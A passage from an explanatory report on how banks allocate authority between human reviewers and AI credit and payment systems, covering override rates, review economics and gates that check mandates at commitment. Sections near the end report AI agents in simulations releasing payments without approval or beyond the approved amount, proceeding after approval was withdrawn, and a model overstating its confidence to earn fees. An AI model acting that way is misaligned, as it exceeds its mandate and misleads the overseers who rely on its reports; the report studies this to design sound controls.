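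| Circumstance | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| The comments mention family support | +86 |
| The comments explain a lawsuit | +60 |
| The comments are long | +52 |
| The borrower also has loans elsewhere | −139 |
| The officer and borrower come from the same place | −105 |
| The officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −70 |
| The officer has little experience of the industry | −68 |
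| The officer decides in the last working hour on a Friday | −63 |
| The officer decides in the half hour before dinner | −37 |

These are associations, and an officer may write more about a borrower who is already a good risk. But the pattern fits the other studies. Officers added value when they had learned something new and lost it when the borrower had several debts, a kind of complexity that Jansen and colleagues found underwriters handled badly.

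The baker's underwriter uses the same accounts and credit history as the model. Unless she talks to the baker, she is unlikely to learn about the supermarket contract, and these results give the bank little reason to expect her to improve on the 9%.

### Targets, favours and tired reviewers

The lower half of the table concerns officers' motives and energy as much as their knowledge. The Chinese company showed every officer's approvals on a large screen in their meeting room to encourage competition. Officers who were behind had a reason to approve weak applications, and bonuses depended partly on how many loans they approved.

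In July 2024 the company began judging its officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their loans from the past year had defaulted, with equal weight on each. Chen and colleagues found that after this change, shared origins and Friday afternoons no longer made a significant difference, and what officers learned from applicants became more valuable. Tiredness became a bigger problem, perhaps because officers were thinking harder. No comparable group of officers kept the old rules, so other changes during 2024 may have contributed.

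Rewards can matter this much without any AI. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that experimented with paying loan officers by volume instead of a fixed salary. Officers paid by volume approved 31% more loans, their average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

The car lender had a similar problem. If risky borrowers wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the lender charged them more and required an exception. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters approved many risky borrowers just below that line and gave them low interest rates. Among loans just below the line, the software's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. The underwriters had an incentive to win business from other lenders, and they knew from the rule how much they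 could lend without the higher charge or an exception.

### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

A bank can try to prevent all this by making the model's answer final. The loan officer then has no right to decide the outcome, but she usually still enters the applicant's details.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost 250,000 applications for personal loans. The ratings were based entirely on hard information, meaning facts, such as income, that someone can in principle verify. Loan officers, who earned more if they made more loans, manipulated the ratings on a significant scale.

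According to an early version of the paper, when an application fell short of the cut-off, officers re-entered it with different details until it passed. Berg and colleagues found that borrowers whose applications needed more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were not simply correcting typing errors.

Suppose the baker's income varies from month to month, and the software estimates her risk at 9% when the officer enters last year's average. If the officer instead enters the average of her best six months, the estimate falls to 7.5% and the software recommends approval. The records would show that the model made the decision and the officer never overrode it, but the officer in effect chose the outcome by choosing which average to enter.

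The bank can detect this by recording how often staff resubmit each application and what they change. It also has to decide who may enter or change the information the model relies on, and treat that permission as part of the authority to lend. The same applies when an AI agent gathers the information, because an agent tasked with getting applications approved could also learn to try different inputs.

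### Deference and blame

Many people fear that a reviewer will accept whatever the software recommends. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The result supports asking officers to think critically, but not setting a quota of overrides, which officers could meet by rejecting good recommendations at random.

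An older experiment shows that the timing of a score also matters. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans averaged less than $1,300. Committees of three or four people discussed each application for an average of 4.7 minutes. If they could not decide, they passed the case to a regional manager or sent the loan officer to collect more information, both of which were expensive for the bank.

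Over four months at eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. The committee either saw no credit score, saw the score at the start, or made a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards.

Committees without a score failed to decide in 11% of cases, and scores reduced this to about 6%. When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, about three-quarters of the improvement appeared in that decision, and they almost never changed it afterwards. The bank calculated the score from information already in the file, so it added little new information. Expecting a score seems to have made the committees work harder on the information they already had.

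The difference between applications with and without scores disappeared by the third month, probably because the committees had learned to guess the scores. The eight branches also had fewer defaults and higher profits than similar branches elsewhere, which suggests that the extra decisions were not careless.

Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why the committees tried harder. They suggest, among other explanations, that a score makes people more willing to decide because they can point to it if the loan fails. They also considered the risk that being able to point to the score would lead people to follow it and ignore what they knew, but found no sign that this reduced the quality of lending.

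A bank could use the same procedure by having the underwriter record her own view before she sees the model's recommendation. In Colombia, making a provisional decision first took no significant extra time. The bank would also learn how often she and the model disagree, which it can't find out if she always sees the recommendation first.

Fear of blame may also stop a reviewer from using what she knows. Before the slider, most of the companies in the experiment by Costello and colleagues used Credit2B's recommendation in the paperwork for approving credit, and some employees needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. The slider changed the limit in the credit report, so an employee could depart from the original number and still have the required document. Lenders with the slider then departed from the recommendations more. They probably knew no more about their customers than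 before, but the slider made it easier to act on what they knew within the company's procedure.

Having enough time matters as well, and so does a readable screen, which the Citigroup trader did not have.

### What an override rate can show

Banks can easily count overrides, but the count alone doesn't show whether human review works. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two underwriters each override 40. Both have an override rate of 4%, even if one overrides mostly wrong recommendations and the other mostly correct ones.

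| | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Underwriter A | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Underwriter B | 10 | 30 | 70 |

The two underwriters have the same override rate, but one prevents 20 wrong decisions and the other, underwriter B, adds 20. If all mistakes are equally costly, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct, so a reviewer who never overrides the model does better than underwriter B.

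A high rate can be just as hard to interpret. At the Chinese lender, the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. The company had brought in the officers because it wanted more approvals, so this figure may not reflect deep distrust of the AI. It also doesn't measure how often officers overrode refusals. Suppose officers approved 100 loans, including 61 that the AI had recommended refusing. They overrode 61% of the AI's refusals if it recommended 100 in total, but only about 6% if it recommended 1,000.

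By the time committees at BancaMia saw the score, it had already helped them reach more decisions. They almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing it, so counting only those changes would miss this effect.

The rate is better evidence of how strongly a lender relies on a score, which is the legal question from the SCHUFA case. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating, because the model, the applicants or the instructions to staff may have changed.

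A bank has to look at results to find out whether the reviewers improve decisions. It can track repayment on the loans that each underwriter approved against the model's recommendation, but not on the loans she refused. It can also give her files with known errors, such as another customer's debts, and count how many she catches. It can have a second underwriter judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation. If both underwriters usually reach the same answer as the model through their own reasoning, a low override rate is less worrying.

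### Recommendations written by language models

Credit2B and BancaMia gave people little more than a number. The experiments with scores did not test how people respond when a language model presents its recommendation as several paragraphs of argument, as it can. The study of the Chinese lender comes closer to testing this, because the lender's AI used language models for part of the analysis and gave officers a written report. But Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the recommendation.

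The findings about people should mostly carry over from numerical recommendations to written ones. A loan officer with a weekly target has the same reason to approve a weak application in either case, and she will review a written argument no better than a number in the half hour before dinner. A persuasive argument may make the reviewer defer more, because she has to find what it leaves out instead of forming a view from the accounts. This is a reason to show her the accounts before the recommendation.

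The advantage humans get from private information may shrink. In 2018, a neural network could not use what a supplier had heard from a customer on the phone. A current model could read the officer's note about the client's daughters, or a transcript of the whole meeting, and change its recommendation. The officer would then be most useful for asking good questions and recording the answers accurately. She might no longer need the final say. But whoever writes the note would still have considerable power over the result, as the officers who re-entered applications showed.

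### Protection for the customer or cover for the bank

Supporters of human review argue that customers need someone who can listen. An applicant involved in a lawsuit, for example, could tell an officer that he was the plaintiff, and the officer could act on it at once. A model without that fact would keep treating the lawsuit as a risk, and so would an appeal system that ran the same data through the same model. Human judgement also seems to have helped when the pandemic made the old records unreliable.

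A person who can approve a customer the software wrongly refused can also refuse one it would have accepted. American mortgage lenders often put applications through automated systems from government-related mortgage programmes. These systems cannot use race in their recommendations, but lenders may then apply stricter standards of their own.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data to examine whether human discretion leads to discrimination. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Differences in credit scores, debts and other measures of risk explained most of the gap. Among applicants with similar measured risks and the same automated recommendation, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic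 and Asian applicants about 1 point more often.

Even those gaps may overstate discrimination. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhutta and colleagues found almost no gap at the least strict lenders and larger gaps at stricter ones, whose loans also performed better. This suggests that some lenders were responding to risks missing from the data. A refusal that goes against an automated recommendation may also come from software rather than a person, since a lender can program in its stricter standards.

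Earlier research was more critical of human lenders. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this work did not account for applicants' credit scores. In the better data, people with discretion treat minority applicants at most somewhat worse, and much of the disadvantage is already present in the risk measures that software also uses.

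Critics of human review also argue that a nominal reviewer changes nothing for the customer but gives the bank someone to blame. If the baker's underwriter has two minutes per file, sees only the information the model used and can't approve anything marked "decline", she will confirm mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. The bank can then tell the baker that a person reviewed her application, and name the underwriter to the regulator as the person responsible.

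Human involvement can also make customers trust advice more. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. They benefited because the advice was good. But a bank could gain the same trust with a banker who approves everything, and customers would then be more likely to follow bad advice too.

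Both sides are right, but about different reviewers. An officer who spends half an hour with the applicant and may approve the loan can protect the applicant, but an underwriter who can only confirm a refusal cannot. It is unfair to hold that underwriter responsible for the outcome. If the bank does not want to give the underwriter the time, information and power to approve the loan, it would be more honest to call the refusal automated and name the executive who chose the 8% cut-off as the person responsible for it.

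## How much authority should a recommendation carry?

An underwriter who confirms every recommendation has the right to decide but does not control the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A bank assigns formal authority in a mandate, but real authority depends on who knows more about the case, so the bank can shift it without noticing.

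In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find the best of several projects. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but if she has learned nothing, picking a project herself could easily lead to a loss, so she approves whatever he proposes. Suppose an underwriter forms an independent view of one file in ten, while the software produces a recommendation for every file. The software's recommendations then determine 90% of the decisions, though it has no formal authority over any of them. If the bank doubles her caseload and she only has time for one file in twenty, that share rises to 95%, even though the mandate hasn't changed.

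The model also gives a value for the right to overrule, which matters only when the superior and the subordinate are both informed and would choose differently. If their efforts stay the same, the right is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B per decision, where E and e are the chances that the superior and the subordinate are informed, B is what the superior's best choice would earn, and α is the share of B that she gets from the subordinate's choice. For the underwriter with a view on one file in ten, suppose the best choice earns £1,000 and the software's recommendations earn 90% of that on average. The right to overrule is then worth 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × £1,000, or £10 a file, before subtracting the cost of her time.

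A superior may still gain by giving up the right to overrule a subordinate, because a subordinate whose decision is final has more reason to investigate. This argument for delegation applies to the people who work alongside a credit model but not to the model itself, which does the same analysis whether or not its answer is final.

### How better AI can weaken a reviewer

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans) models an organisation that gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's interests more closely, but the person can learn useful things about the options by making an effort. The person has little reason to make that effort if their findings will not affect the decision. An organisation that needs the effort is therefore more likely to give the person the final say, and it may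 also spend less on making the AI reliable.

In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) describes the four arrangements that come out of the model:

| Arrangement | Final say | When it suits the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | The AI hardly ever errs, and the organisation can afford to train it that well |
| Unreliable AI | AI | The AI errs often enough that people stay alert and correct it |
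| Augmentation AI | Person | A good AI informs people without removing their reason to investigate |
| Antagonistic AI | Person | People's effort is essential but poorly rewarded, so the AI proposes things they dislike |

Miller's example of augmentation is software that ranks loan applications but does not decide on them. In an antagonistic version, a bank that pays its underwriters by volume could install an overly cautious model, so that the underwriters would have to collect evidence to get a loan approved. This might work, but the bank would have to defend a deliberately skewed credit model to its customers and regulator.

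In the model, a more accurate AI can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 100 cases wrong and an alert underwriter corrects 12 of them, leaving 8 wrong decisions. The bank then buys a better AI that gets only 10 wrong. The underwriter now rarely finds an error, so she stops looking closely and corrects only one, leaving 9. If she had kept catching 60% of the errors, only 4 would have remained.

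These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which a theoretical model cannot measure. The Colombian loan committees worked harder when they expected a score. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) further narrows the conditions for the result, using another theoretical model in which a worker divides limited time among projects and a better AI lets her take on more of them. Joint performance rises with the AI's capability as long as she judges that capability correctly. It still rises, but more slowly, if she underrates the AI, and it can fall if she overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort from each project.

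People misjudge what AI contributes. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 randomised experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time, although it had made them 19% slower. A bank can at least tell its underwriters the model's measured error rate for each type of applicant and update the figure whenever the model changes.

Accurate information will not keep everyone alert, though. Qi and Wang also summarise work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that rewarding people for vigilance gets harder as an AI becomes more reliable. An underwriter who correctly believes that one recommendation in a thousand is wrong has a good reason not to check them.

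### What a review has to achieve

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that each wrong decision costs the bank the same amount, L. Reviewing a recommendation costs £10. Reviewers catch half the errors but also overturn 1% of the 960 sound recommendations, or 9.6 on average.

If each error costs L, acting without review costs 40L. Reviewing everything costs £10,000 and leaves the 20 errors the reviewers missed plus the 9.6 they introduced, so the total is £10,000 + 29.6L. Review is cheaper when 10.4L exceeds £10,000, which means when L is above about £962.

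If the reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 32 remain, and the 9.6 new ones bring the total to 41.6. The bank would have had 40 errors without review, so review never pays, however large L is.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions after review | Review pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41.6 | Never |
| 30% | 37.6 | £4,167 |
| 50% | 29.6 | £962 |
| 80% | 17.6 | £446 |

High stakes strengthen the case for human review only if the reviewers remove more errors than they add, which in this example means catching more than 24% of the errors. With weaker reviewers, review does more harm as the stakes rise. Banks tend to justify review by the size of the possible loss, but they have to measure the catch rate before they set an amount above which a person must review the recommendation.

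When a model improves, reviewers who used to reduce errors can start adding them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those but also overturn 1% of the 990 sound ones. They miss 5 errors and introduce 9.9 on average, so the bank ends up with 14.9 wrong decisions instead of 10.

Reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors are expensive, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output. It also warns that if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

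AI reviewers also vary how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one Anthropic model checked drafts by another. Nine lookups covered every line of a draft. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose the number of lookups, it made either none or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched to full checking at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. An AI reviewer may cost far less than £10 a case, but a bank that wants a consistent amount of checking should set that amount itself.

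The bank can review only the recommendations most likely to be wrong, though identifying them is difficult. Suppose it can pick out 200 recommendations that contain 30 of the 40 errors. Reviewing only those costs £2,000, catches 15 errors and wrongly overturns 1.7 sound recommendations, which leaves 26.7 wrong decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost five times as much and leave more wrong decisions, because reviewers would wrongly overturn more sound recommendations. Reviewing the 200 is worth the cost once L is above about £150.

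### Loss, reversal, checking and harm

Banks often have to assign authority before they have figures like these. Sisodia proposes a Decision Delegation Matrix for such cases. It combines an action's consequences and reversibility with how well the bank can verify it independently.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| More serious, harder to reverse | People decide, and AI mainly finds and reorganises information | AI recommends or prepares the action, and a person must sign it off |
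| Less serious, easier to reverse | AI assists, and people check its output before using it | AI carries out selected actions within limits, with automatic checks, monitoring and a way to undo them |

Software can compare a £300 supplier invoice with the order and the delivery note, so it could also pay the invoice if the supplier would refund a mistake. A large share purchase is easy to check against the client's cash and limits but expensive to undo, so a person should sign it off. The case for letting software close a money-laundering alert is weaker, because a mistake could be serious and nobody normally learns whether the customer was innocent. If analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts from scratch, the bank can check those decisions more reliably and has a better case for letting software close more of them.

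The matrix puts seriousness and reversibility on one axis, although a serious action can be easier to reverse than a minor one. An instant £20 payment to a stranger is minor but may be impossible to recover. A £1 million increase in a company's credit limit is serious, yet the bank can reverse it at no cost until the company draws the money.

In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action at a cost, so she reverses only the mistakes that would cost more than the reversal. If reversing a portfolio rebalancing costs £300 in fees, the client is left with any mistake that costs less than £300. Before a bank calls an action reversible, it should work out how much reversal would cost and how long it will remain possible.

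Sisodia's axes also do not specify whose loss counts. Refusing the baker may cost the bank £1,500 in interest, and the bank can reverse its decision next week. By then, the baker may have lost the supermarket contract. The refusal is minor and reversible for the bank but serious and perhaps final for her. Verification is also weak, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. A bank could fill in the matrix twice, once for its own losses and once for the customer's, and apply the stricter result.

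*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) starts from the effects on people, including their safety and rights. It recommends that a person take part in decisions when the risk is high or medium, and monitor the system and step in when needed if the risk is low. Financial fraud detection is one of its examples for the lighter oversight. That may be right for software that only flags suspicious payments, but if the software also freezes accounts, a false alarm could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Flagging payments and freezing accounts therefore need separate risk ratings.

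Sisodia presents the matrix as a synthesis of other people's evidence, not a regulatory standard, and leaves future research to test whether such criteria predict safe deployments. Until that research is done, two careful managers could put the same action in different cells and neither could prove the other wrong.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

The authority set by the matrix stays the same until somebody revisits it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that recalculates the AI's authority whenever new evidence arrives. Suppose an AI recommends holding 60% of a portfolio in shares, while an older, independently validated method (the reference) recommends 40%. The policy gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and carries out the weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.25, the portfolio would hold 0.25 × 60% + 0.75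 × 40%, or 45%, in shares.

The policy chooses the weight using both recommendations, the AI's record of reliability, its reported confidence and the probabilities it assigns to conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the market is calm or stressed. The policy combines those probabilities with the bank's earlier beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs.

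Suppose the bank believed yesterday that the market was 80% likely to be calm, and it knows that a calm day follows 90% of calm days and 20% of stressed ones. Before looking at today's evidence, it puts the probability of calm at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, and the probability of stress at 24%. The AI reads the news and assigns 30% to calm and 70% to stress. The policy multiplies the two figures for each state, giving 0.30 × 0.76 = 0.228 for calm and 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.168 for stress. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.396, gives the new belief of 58% calm and 42% stressed.

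The policy then calculates Belief-at-Risk, a measure of how dangerous it is to act on this belief:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × expected loss

Uncertainty runs from 0, when the bank is sure of one condition, to 1, when all conditions seem equally likely. The change in belief measures how far the new probabilities have moved from yesterday's. If a stressed day costs 10 and a calm one costs 1, Belief-at-Risk in this example rises from about 2.0 to 5.4, assuming beliefs had been steady until yesterday. The policy sets the AI's weight to get the best expected return after penalties for financial risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. A further penalty multiplies Belief-at-Risk by the AI's weight, so doubt counts against the AI in proportion to how much the bank relies on it. The policy also accounts for how today's choice affects later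 ones.

Dixon tested the policy on 500 simulated market histories for each of four kinds of AI. The table shows average annual growth.

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway through | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

When the AI failed partway through, the portfolio's largest fall in value averaged 12.5% under the policy, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. But the policy captured only a third of the extra growth that the perfect AI offered, and with the bad AI, the bank would have done better to ignore it altogether.

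Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy ranked first for three of four kinds of AI, but the score used for this ranking rewards the kind of balance the policy was designed to strike. On risk-adjusted returns, its average rank was no better than that of a simple rule based on a confidence threshold.

A second test used real market data and stored AI outputs, which Dixon degraded by varying amounts. As the outputs went from degraded to original, the AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, but the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon wanted to check that authority follows the quality of the evidence, not to find a profitable strategy, and the policy passed that check. A bank would still need to know why results worsened as supposedly better evidence received more weight.

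Blending also does not work for every decision, because some, such as refusing a loan, are all-or-nothing. A bank could apply the same idea to loans by lowering the amount that software may approve alone when the software's record worsens.

When Dixon changed only the AI's reported confidence, the AI's weight did not change. The policy is sensibly designed to work this way, but the AI's overconfidence can still affect the result through the probabilities it assigns. If the AI in the example had assigned 95% to stress, the bank's own belief in a stressed market would have risen to 86%. The bank needs to compare such probabilities with actual outcomes before it multiplies anything by them.

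### Letting the model decide when to ask

One way to find the 200 recommendations most worth reviewing is to let the model choose them. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well language models make this choice. It starts from a rule that compares the cost of acting with the cost of escalating. If a model is right with probability *p*, the average cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error, while the cost of escalating is the cost of a person's time. The model should therefore act only when *p* is above 1 − (cost of escalation ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as escalation, the threshold is 75%.

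The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they were, reviewing all 1,000 recommendations in the earlier example would be worthwhile when each error cost more than £250, rather than £962. A bank with ordinary reviewers should therefore let the model act somewhat more often than the rule suggests.

The researchers tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and films. Each model saw a case with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. A loan prediction counted as correct if it matched the recorded approval or rejection, so the experiment does not show whether the models could pick borrowers who repay.

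Every model escalated less when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but the accuracy they required varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases at an accuracy of 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. A model's size and design did not predict its threshold. A bank that swaps one model for another from the same supplier could therefore send its underwriters far more or far fewer cases without changing anyone's mandate.

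The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. A model's average can hide large errors on individual tasks. GPT-5-mini seemed to estimate its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on Wikipedia comments.

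Instructions helped, especially when combined. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error was treated as four times as bad as escalating.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The hint | 62% | 65% |
| The hint and the costs | 64% | 76% |
| The hint and more room to reason | 62% | 73% |
| All three | 79% | 87% |

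Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on films, which the training had left out. Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalation. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned how often it was right and made up an accuracy figure, so the bank has to supply that number.

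These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones will have different thresholds. A bank can measure those thresholds by repeating the experiment on its own cases before it lets a model decide what to escalate.

A model may misreport its chance of success even when it has been given the correct figure. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success and assigned it a role that earned a fee whenever a user handed it a task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. A better basis for authority is the bank's record of how often recommendations of the same type, for the same type of customer, were right. Where that record is poor or short, the software should escalate no matter how confident it sounds.

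### When the customer has a right

Suppose wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank £300 in lost profit. This is far below £962, so by the cost calculation, the bank should let software refuse applicants without review. In the EU, the bank may do this only if the refusals fit one of the exceptions for automated decisions, which don't depend on how much a wrong refusal costs the bank.

The bank should first rule out every arrangement that the law forbids and only then compare the costs of those that remain. Adding expected penalties to L instead would treat a customer's right as something the bank may ignore when it is unlikely to get caught, and no senior manager could offer that calculation to a regulator as evidence of reasonable steps. If each wrong refusal carried a 1% chance of a £20,000 penalty, for example, L would rise from £300 to £500, and review would still cost more than it saved.

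The right to an explanation can rule out a more accurate model. Suppose an American lender finds a model that makes 35 errors per 1,000 applications instead of 40, but cannot work out the specific reasons for the model's refusals. If each error costs £2,000, the model would save £10,000 per 1,000 applications, but the lender could not lawfully use it to refuse anyone. The lender could still use it to choose which applications an underwriter should reread, provided that the underwriter makes the decision and any refusal letter gives her actual reasons.

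Rights also protect people whom the cost calculation leaves out. In the example, review has value only in the 40 cases where the recommendation is wrong. But an applicant whom the software refused correctly has the same right to an explanation as one it refused by mistake.

Compulsory human review can hurt the customers it is meant to protect. Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors increase the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 41.6, so a law that required them to confirm every case would make applicants worse off on average. This is a good argument against reviewing every case, but a much weaker one against a right to reach a person on request. Applicants who ask for a person often have information the model did not have, and human judgement has helped most in such cases. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and a tenth of those applicants ask for a conversation that costs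 £25, the bank spends £750, compared with £10,000 for reviewing everything. The conversations would probably also correct more mistakes, as long as the person who takes the baker's call has the authority to approve her loan.

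## How can authority be checked at the moment of action?

On Monday morning, a manager at a bank approves a supplier payment that an AI agent has prepared for release that afternoon. By then, the bank may have withdrawn the agent's mandate, the check on the supplier's account details may have expired, or another agent may have used up the rest of the daily limit. In any of these cases, the manager's approval no longer authorises the payment, even though it was sound when given.

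*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorised. An agent's login may still work after its authority to make a payment has ended, and an earlier attempt at the same payment may already have gone through. The bank therefore has to check authority again just before it commits the payment, while it can still stop it.

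### Agents that do not wait

A bank could instruct its agents to make this check themselves, but current models do so unreliably. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models simulated banking work in which they had to request approval through a queue and wait for the answer. On nine tasks he audited for compliance, the models moved money in 255 attempts and broke the approval rules in 41 of them.

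| Model | Attempts in which it acted | Acted without approval | Paid a different amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

In one attempt, Gemini had approval to send only $43,650 but sent $51,800 after reading that its request for a larger transfer was still pending, though it waited in another attempt at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol's five wrong amounts were each $20.47 too low, which a real bank might forgive. The tasks were simulated, so the overall rate of 16% doesn't predict what would happen in a live bank. But a bank could not accept Gemini's inconsistency in an employee who releases payments.

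*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies approvals that lapse partway through a task. The experimenter told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Without notice of this, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have found out by looking. Timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised changes by three models, but fewer of those by the other two.

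*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that notice of a withdrawn permission may not reach an agent in time, and that a commitment to another organisation may then be impossible to undo. It is safer to put the check in the system that releases the money, where it works even if the notice never reaches the agent.

### Nine conditions for one payment

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, by Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, describes a design for checking authority over payments. Every payment has to pass through software, called a gate, that tests nine conditions at the moment of commitment.

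| Condition | What must be true when the bank commits |
|---|---|
| Identity | The bank has confirmed the institution, the responsible person and the machine for this payment |
| Scope | The mandate covers this kind of payment, this payee, this amount and this date |
| Policy | The bank's policy allows the proposed outcome |
| Evidence | The facts behind the payment still have the support the bank requires |
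| Configuration | The model, tools, prompts and rules are the versions named in the mandate |
| Human control | The required form of human control is in place |
| No withdrawal | Nobody has revoked the mandate |
| Recovery | The bank could cover the losses if this payment and earlier ones went wrong |
| Recording | The system can store a record of the decision |

The mandate may let the software release a payment automatically, require a person's approval, or have a person monitor payments and stop bad ones. An approval counts only for the payment, mandate, policy and software version that the person saw, and it lapses if the evidence changes. Monitoring counts as human control only if staff have enough time to intervene. If a payment leaves four minutes after a problem appears, and staff need five minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the payment, the bank has no human control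 over that payment.

In the paper's worked example, an agent proposes a payment of 60 units. The bank has already used 20 units of a cap of 100, and any payment above 50 needs a person's approval. The agent's assessment takes place at time 0 and the commitment at time 10. If the approval is valid and the other conditions hold, the gate adds 60 to the 20 already used. The total of 80 is within the cap, so the bank commits to the payment.

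Suppose a second agent had also prepared a payment of 60 units at time 0. That payment would have fitted under the cap then, because the bank had paid out only 20 units. But the first payment has since raised the total to 80, and the second would raise it to 140, so the gate holds the second payment even if a person has approved it. The bank can still release up to 20 units, and it could do so automatically because that amount is below the approval threshold.

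The gate has to check the cap and record the new total in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, it could check two payments against the same total of 20, approve both and bring the total to 140. The order of events also determines whether withdrawing the mandate stops a payment. In the example, a withdrawal at time 9 or 10 stops the payment, but one at time 11 is too late.

The recovery condition is unusual, because most limits apply only to the amount paid out. Suppose that in a bad scenario the bank would lose 2 units on earlier payments and 8 on the new one. It has a general reserve of 6 and an insurance policy worth 4 that covers only the earlier payments. The total cover of 10 equals the total loss, but only the reserve can pay for the new loss, so the bank is 2 units short. The gate would hold this payment, even though a check that compared only the totals would release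 it.

### What the tests show

Kurz and colleagues ran the gate on 144 constructed histories, in which something might change between assessment and commitment. By their rules, the bank should have released the payment in 21 and blocked it in 123. Two versions of the software that checked current conditions handled all 144 correctly. A version that reused the earlier state released 23 of the 123 payments it should have blocked and blocked one of the 21 it should have released.

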